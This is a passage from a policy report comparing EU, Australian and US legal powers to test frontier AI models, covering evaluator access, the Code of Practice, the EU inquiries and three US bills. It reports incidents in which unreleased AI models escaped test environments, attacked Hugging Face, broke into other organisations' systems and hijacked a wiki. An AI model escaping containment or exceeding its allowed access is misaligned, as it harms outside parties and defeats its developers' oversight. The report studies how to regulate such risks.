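| Information (Article 91) | It needs the information to assess compliance, or its scientific panel makes a substantiated request | Demand documents and answers by a deadline |
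| Evaluation (Article 92) | The AI Office has consulted the board of member states, and either the information is insufficient to assess compliance or there is a systemic risk to investigate | Test the model, or appoint experts to do so, with access through an interface or other technical means, including source code |
| Measures (Article 93) | The measure is "necessary and appropriate"; a request to reduce a risk also requires an evaluation that raised serious and substantiated concern | Ask the developer to comply, reduce the risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model |
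| Fines (Article 101) | The developer broke the rules intentionally or negligently, which includes refusing information, access or a measure | Impose a fine of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

If the Commission suspects a systemic risk, it can start an evaluation without first finding the developer's paperwork inadequate. A warning from the scientific panel, a group of 60 independent experts appointed in June 2026, can prompt this. In practice, the AI Office prefers to begin with informal talks. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* calls these the "first tool of choice" and reserves the formal powers for cases where talks are not enough.

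Lawyers disagree about how much Article 93 adds. Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told MLex (2026) that the AI Office can't restrict models from the European market and that fines are its strongest power. Article 93 allows the Commission only to "request" that a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a model, so Scannell is right that the penalty for refusing is a fine.

For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum fine would be €600 million. If launching three months early were worth €1 billion to the company, it could gain more than the fine by refusing to wait, though another refusal might bring another fine. The €15 million figure applies only to companies with a turnover below €500 million. A developer can challenge a fine in the EU's Court of Justice, which may cancel, reduce or increase it.

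### The access and the experts

The Act's wording on access is brief, so the European Commission added detail in *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which came into force on 10 August, eight days after the powers themselves. The Commission can ask for a model's weights, access to the computers that host it, the ability to inspect and change the system while it runs, and everything the developer's own employees can see.

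For tests on a developer's servers, the regulation also lets the Commission set a minimum speed and capacity and make the developer switch off any logging that would record what the testers do. American and British testers have to negotiate for these terms. The Future of Life Institute (2026), an advocacy group, welcomed a draft of the logging rule.

A request must still be "appropriate to the objectives of the evaluation", so a developer could often reasonably argue that a test of refusals doesn't require access to the model's weights.

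The Commission chooses the outside experts from a standing list, from the scientific panel or through public procurement, and judges their independence itself. The experts don't need accreditation. The Commission has to consider whether they share owners, staff or resources with a developer, and any contracts with developers over at least the previous 12 months. These links don't automatically disqualify an expert, which is probably for the best because most people who can evaluate a frontier model have worked with a developer. The developer can object to an expert in writing, but the Commission decides.

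The Commission can therefore choose the testers, run the evaluation, judge the result and impose the fine itself. But developers have more protection than under the American order, because the Commission must show them its preliminary findings and give them at least 21 days to reply before it fines them.

### Whether the Commission can test before release

The Act doesn't give the Commission a general right to test models before release, and Article 92 doesn't mention release. Developers don't have to submit each new model, wait a fixed number of days or get approval to launch it.

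The Commission may still be able to demand access to some unreleased models. Developers must notify it when they know they are developing one of the most advanced models, so it can learn of a model well before launch. It could then ask for access on one of the two grounds in Article 92. The developer would have to agree only if the Act covers models that are not yet on the market.

The implementing regulation also comes close to letting the Commission stop a launch. In urgent cases the Commission can order interim measures before it opens formal proceedings, "including preventing a general-purpose AI model from being made available on the market". There must be a risk of serious damage and preliminary evidence that the developer has broken the Act, so a worrying test score alone would not be enough. A developer might also argue in court that the Commission exceeded its powers, because the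 Act calls for detailed rules on evaluations and fines, and Article 93 provides only for requests.

The prospect of these powers gave the Commission something to bargain with in the spring of 2026, when it wanted to examine Anthropic's Mythos. OpenAI had voluntarily given the Commission access to a new model. According to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, a Commission spokesman said that once the powers began in August, "we will ensure to receive, if needed, (Mythos) access". By 1 June Anthropic had agreed to let ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, join its partner programme, as Bloomberg Law reported in *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026). The prospect of enforcement may have helped, but Anthropic chose to admit ENISA as a partner two months before any developer could have been fined.

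### Outside evaluators under the Code of Practice

The EU's main route to testing before release is the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025. Signing is voluntary, and developers that sign can use the code to show that they meet their duties under the AI Act. Other developers have the same duties but must show compliance in another way.

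Under the Code's safety and security chapter, signatories assess a model's systemic risks before they place it on the market. As part of this assessment, they commit to having qualified independent external evaluators, as well as their own staff, test the model. The evaluators need significant expertise in the risk in question, technical skill and experience in testing models, and suitable information security, and they must agree to protect commercial secrets. The Code doesn't require evaluators to be accredited, so in practice the developer decides who is qualified.

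Signatories promise these evaluators adequate access, information, time and computing power. Depending on the risk, access can include a version of the model with the fewest safeguards and a view of its internal workings. The Code's example of adequate time is 20 business days. Signatories also promise not to store or analyse the evaluators' prompts and the model's answers without permission.

There are two exceptions. One applies when the model is "similarly safe or safer" than a model that has already been through the process. To use it, the developer must show that the new model presents no materially different risks, scores no higher on relevant benchmarks, and has no known difference that would make it more dangerous. This saves evaluators from repeating work on minor updates. But the developer makes the comparison, and the quick benchmarks it relies on could miss an ability that only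 skilled elicitation would reveal.

The other exception applies when the developer searches for qualified evaluators and finds none. The Code gives a public call open for 20 business days as an example of a sufficient search. The developer may then go ahead without outside testing, but must account for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable. Because so few evaluators are available, searches could often fail. A developer that followed both examples would need about eight weeks, four to search and four to test, so one that started its search late would save time if nobody applied.

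The AI Office gets the developer's report on the model by launch, or in some cases up to 15 business days later. It can use the report to check whether outside testing took place, but often too late to change the release.

Signatories also commit to giving a suitable number of outside evaluators free access to the model after launch, including the version with the fewest safeguards. They promise not to take legal action against evaluators who test in good faith and follow the rules. These terms give researchers better access than ordinary customers have and let them look for problems that the first evaluators missed.

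The list of signatories that the Commission published in August 2025 included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, which contains these testing commitments. Meta refused to sign, and no major Chinese developer was on the list.

### The inquiries to OpenAI and Anthropic

The first serious use of the new powers concerns accidents during testing. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that unreleased models had left their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. At the end of that month Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into the systems of three organisations during cybersecurity tests.

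By early September the Commission had sent information requests to more than 30 AI companies around the world. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, said in October that the requests covered security, outside evaluation and the monitoring of models after release. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were under investigation over the hacks. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reported that both companies had volunteered documents, but that the AI Office found the documents insufficient and sent formal requests.

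On 4 December Bloomberg, citing unnamed sources, reported that the Commission was preparing formal proceedings against both companies. The proceedings could begin that month or slip to January, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). A spokesperson said the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was still assessing the replies.

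Four months after it gained its powers, the Commission was therefore still at the first step, at least in public, and had not announced an evaluation under Article 92. This is slow compared with the American export controls of June, but companies know which law applies and can respond before the Commission imposes any measures.

Incident reports may give the Commission a simpler case. The Code gives signatories five days to first report a serious cybersecurity breach involving a model. According to Soares's *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (2026), the Commission has acknowledged that OpenAI failed to submit a required report about an incident in May, in which its models left a test environment and interacted with RubyGems, a library of shared software. OpenAI did report a later incident in which its agents took over a dormant German wiki. The Act requires reports without undue delay,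 but the Commission would not say when OpenAI sent this report, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*.

Timing could cause another dispute. Both companies disclosed their main incidents before 2 August 2026, when the Commission gained the power to fine them. Their duties had applied for a year by then, and the implementing regulation allows fines for up to five years after the conduct. But the companies could argue that the Commission can't fine them for anything they did before that date.

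### Two readings of the research exemption

The larger dispute is whether the Act covers these tests at all. Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development of AI models before they are placed on the market or put into service. This exclusion does not apply to testing in real-world conditions.

On the narrow reading, the Act doesn't apply because the companies were testing unreleased models. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model supports this reading, since it excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. The exception for real-world testing doesn't fit an escape very well either. The Act defines such testing as temporary trials of an AI system outside the laboratory to gather data and check that the system meets the rules, and nobody planned the attack on Hugging Face as such a trial. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI,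 Anthropic* (2026) reports that Scannell told Euronews it was "a bit of a stretch" to treat an escaped agent as one that the company had put into service.

On the broad reading, the exemption protects work inside a laboratory and ends when the model affects people outside it. An explanatory passage at the start of the Act supports this, saying that a developer's use of its own model doesn't count as placing it on the market if the use is purely internal, isn't essential to a product or service for others, and doesn't affect the rights of people in the EU. The attack on Hugging Face reportedly affected customers in the EU. *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026) warns companies not to assume that a model they keep in-house falls outside the Act. The Commission told MLex that internal use might count as market placement and that it would assess each incident separately.

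The Commission also told Soares that the duty to assess and reduce systemic risks applies "across the entire lifecycle of the model", starting with its main training run. A developer that releases a model could therefore be at fault for a poor risk assessment months earlier, even if the Commission could not have stepped in at the time. This reasoning wouldn't cover a model that never reaches the market.

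The narrow reading fits the wording better when a test stays sealed. The broad reading is more convincing after a model has broken into someone else's computers, because the exemption is meant to protect research, not to excuse damage to outsiders. The Act's explanatory passages can guide a court but can't override its articles, so the outcome is uncertain. Sergey Lagodinsky, a member of the European Parliament who helped negotiate the Act, told MLex that a case-by-case approach was "not enough for legal certainty", and that the Act would need updating if the exemption turned out to be as wide as some fear.

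Even if the Commission wins this argument, it won't gain a routine right to test models before release. "We won't enforce in the testing phase," an official told Euronews on condition of anonymity. The official said the Act becomes enforceable if a model escapes and affects the EU market, which the Commission compares to a virus escaping from a laboratory. Under this approach, the Commission could investigate an unreleased model after an accident but would have no control over earlier tests.

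### Evaluation capacity at the AI Office

Staffing also limits how fast the Commission can use its powers. Before August, about 40 of the AI Office's 140 staff worked on AI safety, according to Pisonero Hernández of the news service Agence Europe. The Next Web counted 36 people in the unit that would use the new powers, and Fortune (2026) reported that the office was adding 38. These figures probably overlap, but even their total would be roughly the size of UK AISI's technical staff, and the European officials also have to handle documents, legal procedure and more than 30 companies.

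In 2025 the office invited bids for about €9 million of technical assistance on AI safety, divided into six contracts. Five cover particular risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; hacking; loss of control; harmful manipulation; and wider effects on society. The sixth is for software to test AI agents. The total is about an eighth of what UK AISI receives in a year, and it has to pay for risk analysis as well as tests.

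The scientific panel gives the Commission expert advice but does not provide a laboratory. Its members serve part-time, and most work in universities. At a special meeting on 9 October, they discussed the summer's incidents and the growing difficulty of monitoring models. According to Bot Mutiny's account of the Euronews story, they worried that many incidents go unreported. The Commission could appoint some of them to evaluate a model, but they would still need computers, a secure environment and time away from their jobs.

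Brando Benifei, one of the Parliament's lead negotiators on the Act, told Soares that the AI Office already has the legal powers and now needs political backing, resources and technical expertise. He is right about the resources, because the office can make little use of its right to demand a model's weights without somewhere safe to store them.

### Australia's proposal

Australia is at an earlier stage than the European Union. On 10 November 2026 its government announced plans for a dedicated AI regulator, incident reporting and independent evaluations of models, with legislation expected in early 2027. Until Parliament passes a law, developers have no new duty to hand over a model.

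In September 2024 the government published a proposals paper on mandatory guardrails for high-risk AI, including the most capable general-purpose models. Developers would have had to test their models and have their compliance assessed, but the paper left open whether developers, independent firms or public bodies would do the assessments. The National AI Plan of December 2025 relied mainly on existing laws instead, so the new announcement partly revives the 2024 proposal.

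Bot Mutiny's list of incidents involving OpenAI's agents includes access to a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Under a reporting duty, the regulator would learn about such cases, but it would need an evaluation to find out whether the next model is likely to do the same.

Australia has not yet decided its rules on access. The most important choice is whether evaluators can demand access to a model before release or only once Australians can use it. The European dispute suggests that the law should state this explicitly, along with what happens if an unreleased model escapes and does damage in Australia. The law also needs to specify which version evaluators get, for how long, on whose computers, and what a developer risks by refusing. Australia could copy much of the European list of access rights, including the ban on logging.

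Australia has also not decided who will count as an independent evaluator. The National Association of Testing Authorities, which already accredits laboratories and inspection bodies there, could accredit evaluators once there is an agreed method for testing frontier models. The regulator could instead approve evaluators itself, as the Commission does. That would be quicker, but the same body would then choose the tester and make the decision about the model.

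Australia's small market limits what any Australian testing law can achieve. If the law required 20 business days of testing before a model went on sale in the country, a developer could launch everywhere else without waiting, and attackers abroad could use the model against Australian networks from the first day. Australia would gain more from early results that it can trust. The law could let the regulator accept tests by UK AISI or another foreign institute, if the institute shares its full records and the developer agrees. It could also reserve local evaluators for questions that foreign testers are unlikely to ask.

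## Bills before the US Congress

No American agency has a legal right to test a model before its release. In July 2026 the Congressional Research Service suggested that Congress consider whether to keep relying on voluntary testing or to require tests of some models. By December three proposals to require tests were circulating. Under all three, a regulator in the Commerce Department would set up tests for advanced models, and the government could block a dangerous one, according to Hashim, Irwin and Ford's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026).

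### The three proposals

The oldest of these bills, the FRONTIER Act, began in June as part of a discussion draft called the Great American AI Act. On 23 July Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the part on frontier models as a separate bill. King, a researcher at the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, writes that under that version licensed independent verification organisations would assess whether each very large developer had an adequate safety framework for reducing catastrophic risk. Trahan has since revised the bill.

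Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, announced the MONITOR Act on 3 December. It would create a licensing system requiring developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model.

The Safe and Accountable Federal Evaluations of Artificial Intelligence (SAFE AI) Act comes from Representatives Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs, both Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Republican. It would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies use them internally or release them. Models would have to meet government safety standards. Developers would also be liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties, such as a break-in during a test.

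The table follows Hashim and colleagues' comparison of the three bills and fills some gaps from earlier versions of FRONTIER, marked by month. A dash means the comparison gives no answer.

| | SAFE (draft) | MONITOR | FRONTIER (revised) | Voluntary arrangement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who tests | Government evaluators inside the company | Independent verification organisations | Independent verification organisations | The Commerce Department's testing centre, the NSA and other agencies, if the developer agrees |
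| At what stage | Before internal use and before release; limits may also apply during development | Before release | July: an assessment of the company's framework, and a report when it releases a model | Up to 30 days before trusted partners get the model |
| Who writes the standard | The government | The Commerce regulator sets up the evaluations | No binding federal safety standard | The NSA with other agencies, for the classified cyber threshold |
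| Who licenses the verifiers | Not needed for the government's own tests | – | June: the Commerce Department's testing centre | Nobody |
| Who pays | – | – | June: $100 million a year for the testing centre; no answer for the verifiers | Agencies, from existing budgets |
| Who may block a model | The Commerce Secretary | The government, by withholding approval | The government; July: the Commerce Secretary, by emergency order | Nobody, under the order itself |
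| When duties start | Emergency orders almost at once; most other measures after 18 months | – | – | No duties; agencies completed the framework in August 2026 |

The gaps about payment matter because, if developers choose and pay their own verifiers, MONITOR and FRONTIER would recreate the incentives that led auditors in Gujarat to file false reports. The *GAAIA Discussion Draft Section-by-Section*, from the office of Rep. Lori Trahan, describes a bill that would authorise $100 million for the centre for each year from 2027 to 2029, ten times what it gets now. An authorisation only permits spending, so Congress would still have to appropriate the money.

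The July version of FRONTIER covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). That is ten times the European Union's threshold. Developers keep getting more capability from the same amount of computing power, so a model could be among the strongest of its year and still fall below the bill's threshold.

None of the three bills would override stronger state laws, so a developer could face a federal verifier and an Illinois auditor in the same year. An earlier version of FRONTIER, from July, would have stopped states from passing new laws on transparency, outside audits and incident reporting by frontier developers, according to *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*.

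### One model under four sets of rules

Suppose a developer finishes training a closed model called Heron on 1 March. Its staff want to start using it on 15 March to write code for the next model. Trusted partners are due to get it on 1 May and the public on 22 May. Suppose also that each bill is law and fully in force, that a round of tests takes four weeks, and that Heron turns out to be able to break into a defended company network without help.

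Under the voluntary arrangement, the developer can ask the NSA whether Heron is a covered frontier model and then hand it over on 1 April at the earliest. By then the developer's staff will have been using it for 17 days. If the test goes badly, officials can ask the developer to wait. The order doesn't let them require it to, though the Commerce Department might try export controls again, as it did with Fable 5.

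FRONTIER would not delay the staff either. A verifier has already assessed the developer's safety framework, and the developer publishes a report on Heron when it releases the model. There is no federal safety standard that Heron must meet. If the framework calls for stronger filters on such a model and the developer has added them, the launch will probably go ahead. The Commerce Secretary could still stop it with an emergency order, but only if someone first tells the Secretary what Heron can do. In the July version, such an order could also suspend a model in internal use.

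Under MONITOR, a verifier tests Heron and the developer applies for approval. Its staff can probably use the model in the meantime, since the approval concerns release. The main difference is that if the government does nothing, the model goes on sale on 22 May under FRONTIER but stays off the market under MONITOR. An understaffed regulator would therefore let dangerous models through under FRONTIER and delay harmless ones under MONITOR. Drafters also have to settle whether giving Heron to partners counts as a release. If it does, the developer needs approval three weeks sooner.

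Of the four bills, only SAFE would affect the plan for 15 March. Evaluators would have to test Heron before staff use it, so a test starting on 1 March would delay internal use until 29 March. Evaluators already working in the building could shorten the delay by testing unfinished versions during training. They would test Heron again before release, and the Commerce Secretary could block it if it did not meet the government's standard.

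The two weeks of internal use matter because some of the worst incidents of 2026 involved unreleased models, including the OpenAI models that attacked Hugging Face in July. MONITOR's approval process would have come too late to prevent that attack.

### Government evaluators or licensed verifiers

Supporters of verification organisations argue that technology moves too fast for government rules. Fathom, a group that promotes independent verification, says the FRONTIER bill sets one public standard (adequate mitigation of catastrophic risk) and lets competing verifiers improve their methods for checking it. A private body can also pay more than a government salary and change a test without waiting for a rulemaking.

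Competition helps only if it rewards careful work. When developers choose their verifiers, a verifier can also compete by being easy to satisfy. Fathom's co-founder, Andrew Freedman, wants verifiers to be "accountable for real-world outcomes", which would give them a reason to be strict. But disasters are too rare for this to work well. Suppose a careless verifier's clients each have a 1% chance of a serious accident every year, and a careful one's have a 0.5% chance. With six clients each, the careless verifier has about a 55% chance of getting through ten years without an accident (0.99⁶⁰), compared with 74% for the careful one, so either would probably have a clean record. A licensing body would learn more from proficiency tests and spot-checks than from accident records.

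Government evaluators have no client to please, but there are not enough of them. Placing ten in each of six companies would take 60 evaluators, who would cost $15 million a year at the $250,000 per specialist assumed earlier. That is 50% more than the Commerce Department's testing centre gets now. Congress could easily afford it, but finding 60 people who can test a frontier model and would accept a government job is much harder.

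The government would still have this problem if it relied on verification organisations. Commerce Department staff would have to license them, notice when one is too lenient, and decide whether to approve a model or stop it. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* argues that the July bill does little to establish the office responsible for this work. A weak office could approve whatever the verifiers send, as the FAA in effect did with Boeing's 737 MAX.

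SAFE's weak point is its lack of independence from politicians. The Commerce Department would run the tests and its Secretary would decide whether to block a model, so the same person could put pressure on both the finding and the decision. MONITOR at least puts the testers outside the department. But evaluators inside a company see things that a visiting verifier doesn't, such as how staff use an unreleased model and which warnings they ignore.

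Where evaluators work and who employs them are separate choices. In September, Schiff (2026) wrote in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* that "truly independent monitors" inside AI companies were one of the most promising suggestions and that the law should require them. Verifiers under his bill could also work in a developer's offices. A sensible compromise would be to let government evaluators work inside the companies, as in SAFE, and have a licensed verifier repeat some of their tests with its own software. This would cost more, but neither a minister nor a developer could easily suppress a bad result.

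### What happens during the 18 months

If the president signed SAFE on 1 July 2027, most of its measures would start on 1 January 2029. At the recent pace of about six new models every three months, developers would release around 36 models in those 18 months. Hashim and colleagues, who consider SAFE the strongest of the three bills, call this delay its biggest problem.

One reason for some delay is that a standard written in a hurry might be one that every model passes. The Institute for Security and Technology criticised OpenAI's published plan for federal rules because its most important requirements, including evaluations of severe risks and third-party audits, depended on methods that don't exist yet. The institute said the plan presented a sequence of steps as a list of obligations, without stating what had to come first. The same objection applies to all three bills.

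Evaluators don't need a finished standard to start examining models. Congress could require access within, for example, 60 days and leave the standards for later. Evaluators would then have more than a year of experience by the time the standards took effect, which would probably make the standards better.

Earlier access would also make the emergency power safer to use. Under the draft, the Commerce Secretary could halt a model almost immediately, but the evaluators who might supply evidence for that decision would get access much later. Until then, the Secretary would depend on voluntary tests, news of accidents and tips from other companies, such as the Amazon report that led to the export controls on Anthropic.

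### Amodei's outline and Anthropic's draft

SAFE would also let the Commerce Department's testing centre slow AI development. The centre could make companies set and "adhere to bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities", or on what goes into developing a model. It could also require them to keep a specified level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues conclude that these powers would in effect let the centre ban fully automated AI research and development. SAFE is the first bill to deal directly with AI systems that build their successors.

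Dario Amodei of Anthropic had proposed something similar in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026). His outline for a law includes mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside the laboratories and government power to block risky training. A developer would also have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. He opposes a general pause. If the wait ran from the end of training, Heron's developer could not use Heron to help build its successor until between 30 April and 30 May, one to two months later than under SAFE with a four-week test. SAFE lets the agency set the length of any such wait, which the agency can adjust as models change but can also be persuaded to shorten.

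A month earlier, Politico had published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, judged the draft much weaker than FRONTIER and wrote that it arguably made keeping a dangerous model off the market legally harder than under existing law. According to Stanciuc's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026), other safety advocates agreed, one of them "viscerally angry", and Anthropic said that it would revise the draft.

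In May, David Sacks warned Trump that voluntary review could turn into licensing. He later called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). The term means rules that end up serving the companies they are supposed to control. The worry is reasonable, because a rule that costs every developer $5 million a year takes 0.1% of the revenue of a company with $5 billion in sales, but 10% for one with $50 million. Anthropic would also know the tests better than a newcomer, since it has worked with government testers since 2024.

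The charge fits the October draft better than the November outline. A company that writes its own bill and makes it hard to block a model is doing roughly what Sacks describes. The outline's compulsory wait before using much stronger models would first affect the leading developer and give its competitors time to catch up. The wait could still help Anthropic if the law exempted models it already had, or if the company's staff advised on what "much stronger" means. Congress can guard against both by having people with no stake in a developer write those definitions.

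### Other developers

Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk backed a slowdown that Amodei had called for in September, according to Axios. In December Altman and his colleague Greg Brockman called for standards to ensure that people "remain in control of the future". A company can make general statements like these while opposing every specific duty in a bill. The OpenAI plan that the Institute for Security and Technology criticised is more concrete, and in it the company accepts outside audits.

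Parts of the industry have resisted even FRONTIER's approach. Under the June draft, verifiers licensed by CAISI would audit frontier developers, and each violation would carry a civil penalty of $1 million. *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*, in the Washington Examiner, quotes an industry complaint about the draft's "aggressive auditing regime" and its demands for data. A company that spends billions on computers could easily pay $1 million to launch on time, so the penalty would work only if violations added up quickly.

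The sponsors of the July bill tried to reassure small companies. Representative Scott Franklin, a Republican cosponsor, said that it covered only "the handful of companies developing the most powerful frontier AI models" and tied coverage to heavy spending on research, according to *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, from Rep. Jay Obernolte's office. That answers most of the complaint about fixed costs, but it doesn't help a small company whose customers come to prefer models with official approval. Some open-weight developers already feared this effect from the voluntary framework, and MONITOR would make the approval formal.

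Open-weight developers have two further reasons to worry. The July definition of a frontier model counts the computing used for both the original training run and later substantial modifications. A small firm that retrained somebody else's large open model might therefore count as a frontier developer, although smaller companies would have lighter duties. SAFE's liability rule could be more serious, because developers cannot control downloaded copies of an open model. Unless the final text specifies who is responsible for those copies, a careful lawyer might advise against releasing the weights. Some safety advocates would welcome that, but it would also leave the market for open models to Chinese companies.

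### Status and prospects

None of the three is close to becoming law. SAFE is a discussion draft that its sponsors have not yet introduced. When they published an outline on 19 November, Beyer said they were still consulting experts and working with the relevant committees, according to *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026). SAFE is the only one of the three with backers in both parties, though Maloy is its only Republican.

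Schiff announced MONITOR on 3 December, and Targeted News Service carried the announcement. As of 5 December, there has been no time for a hearing.

The July version of the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, has advanced furthest. It had four cosponsors besides Obernolte and Trahan. One of them, the Democrat Suhas Subramanyam, wanted a committee to take it up in September and add rules on containing models after the attack on Hugging Face, according to Kelley's *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* (2026). Obernolte has not formally joined the revised version, although Trahan says they are still talking. The July bill was meant to set uniform national standards and avoid a patchwork of state rules, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, while the revision would let stronger state laws stand. That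 change may be why Obernolte has not joined, but neither he nor Trahan has said so.

Getting through committee would not be enough either. Eleven AI bills cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September, according to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026). Any bill not passed before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 lapses, so the sponsors will almost certainly have to reintroduce their bills in the next Congress.

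Democrats will control that Congress, which makes hearings likely. Safety and consumer groups, including Consumer Reports and Public Citizen, have already asked the Senate for binding government standards and mandatory independent audits, in a letter published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026). But most bills need 60 of 100 votes in the Senate, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber. Trump has signed an order that disclaims any licensing requirement, so he would probably veto MONITOR as it stands.

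He might be less hostile to a law that gave his officials powers they already use informally. The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, argues that the administration's separate steps since April together amount to a licensing system. Hashim and colleagues think MONITOR would in effect write the same approach into law. A statute would give developers published criteria and a way to appeal, which they lack now. But it would also limit what officials can do by phone or letter, and the administration may not want to accept that.

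The most likely law for 2027 is one close to FRONTIER, with licensed verifiers, incident reports and an emergency power, because that bill requires the least of companies and once had Republican sponsors. SAFE's government evaluators would have a better chance if another serious accident happened first. Republicans would probably ask for limits on state laws in return for their votes, and Democrats would have to decide how much federal testing would justify giving up the Illinois audits.
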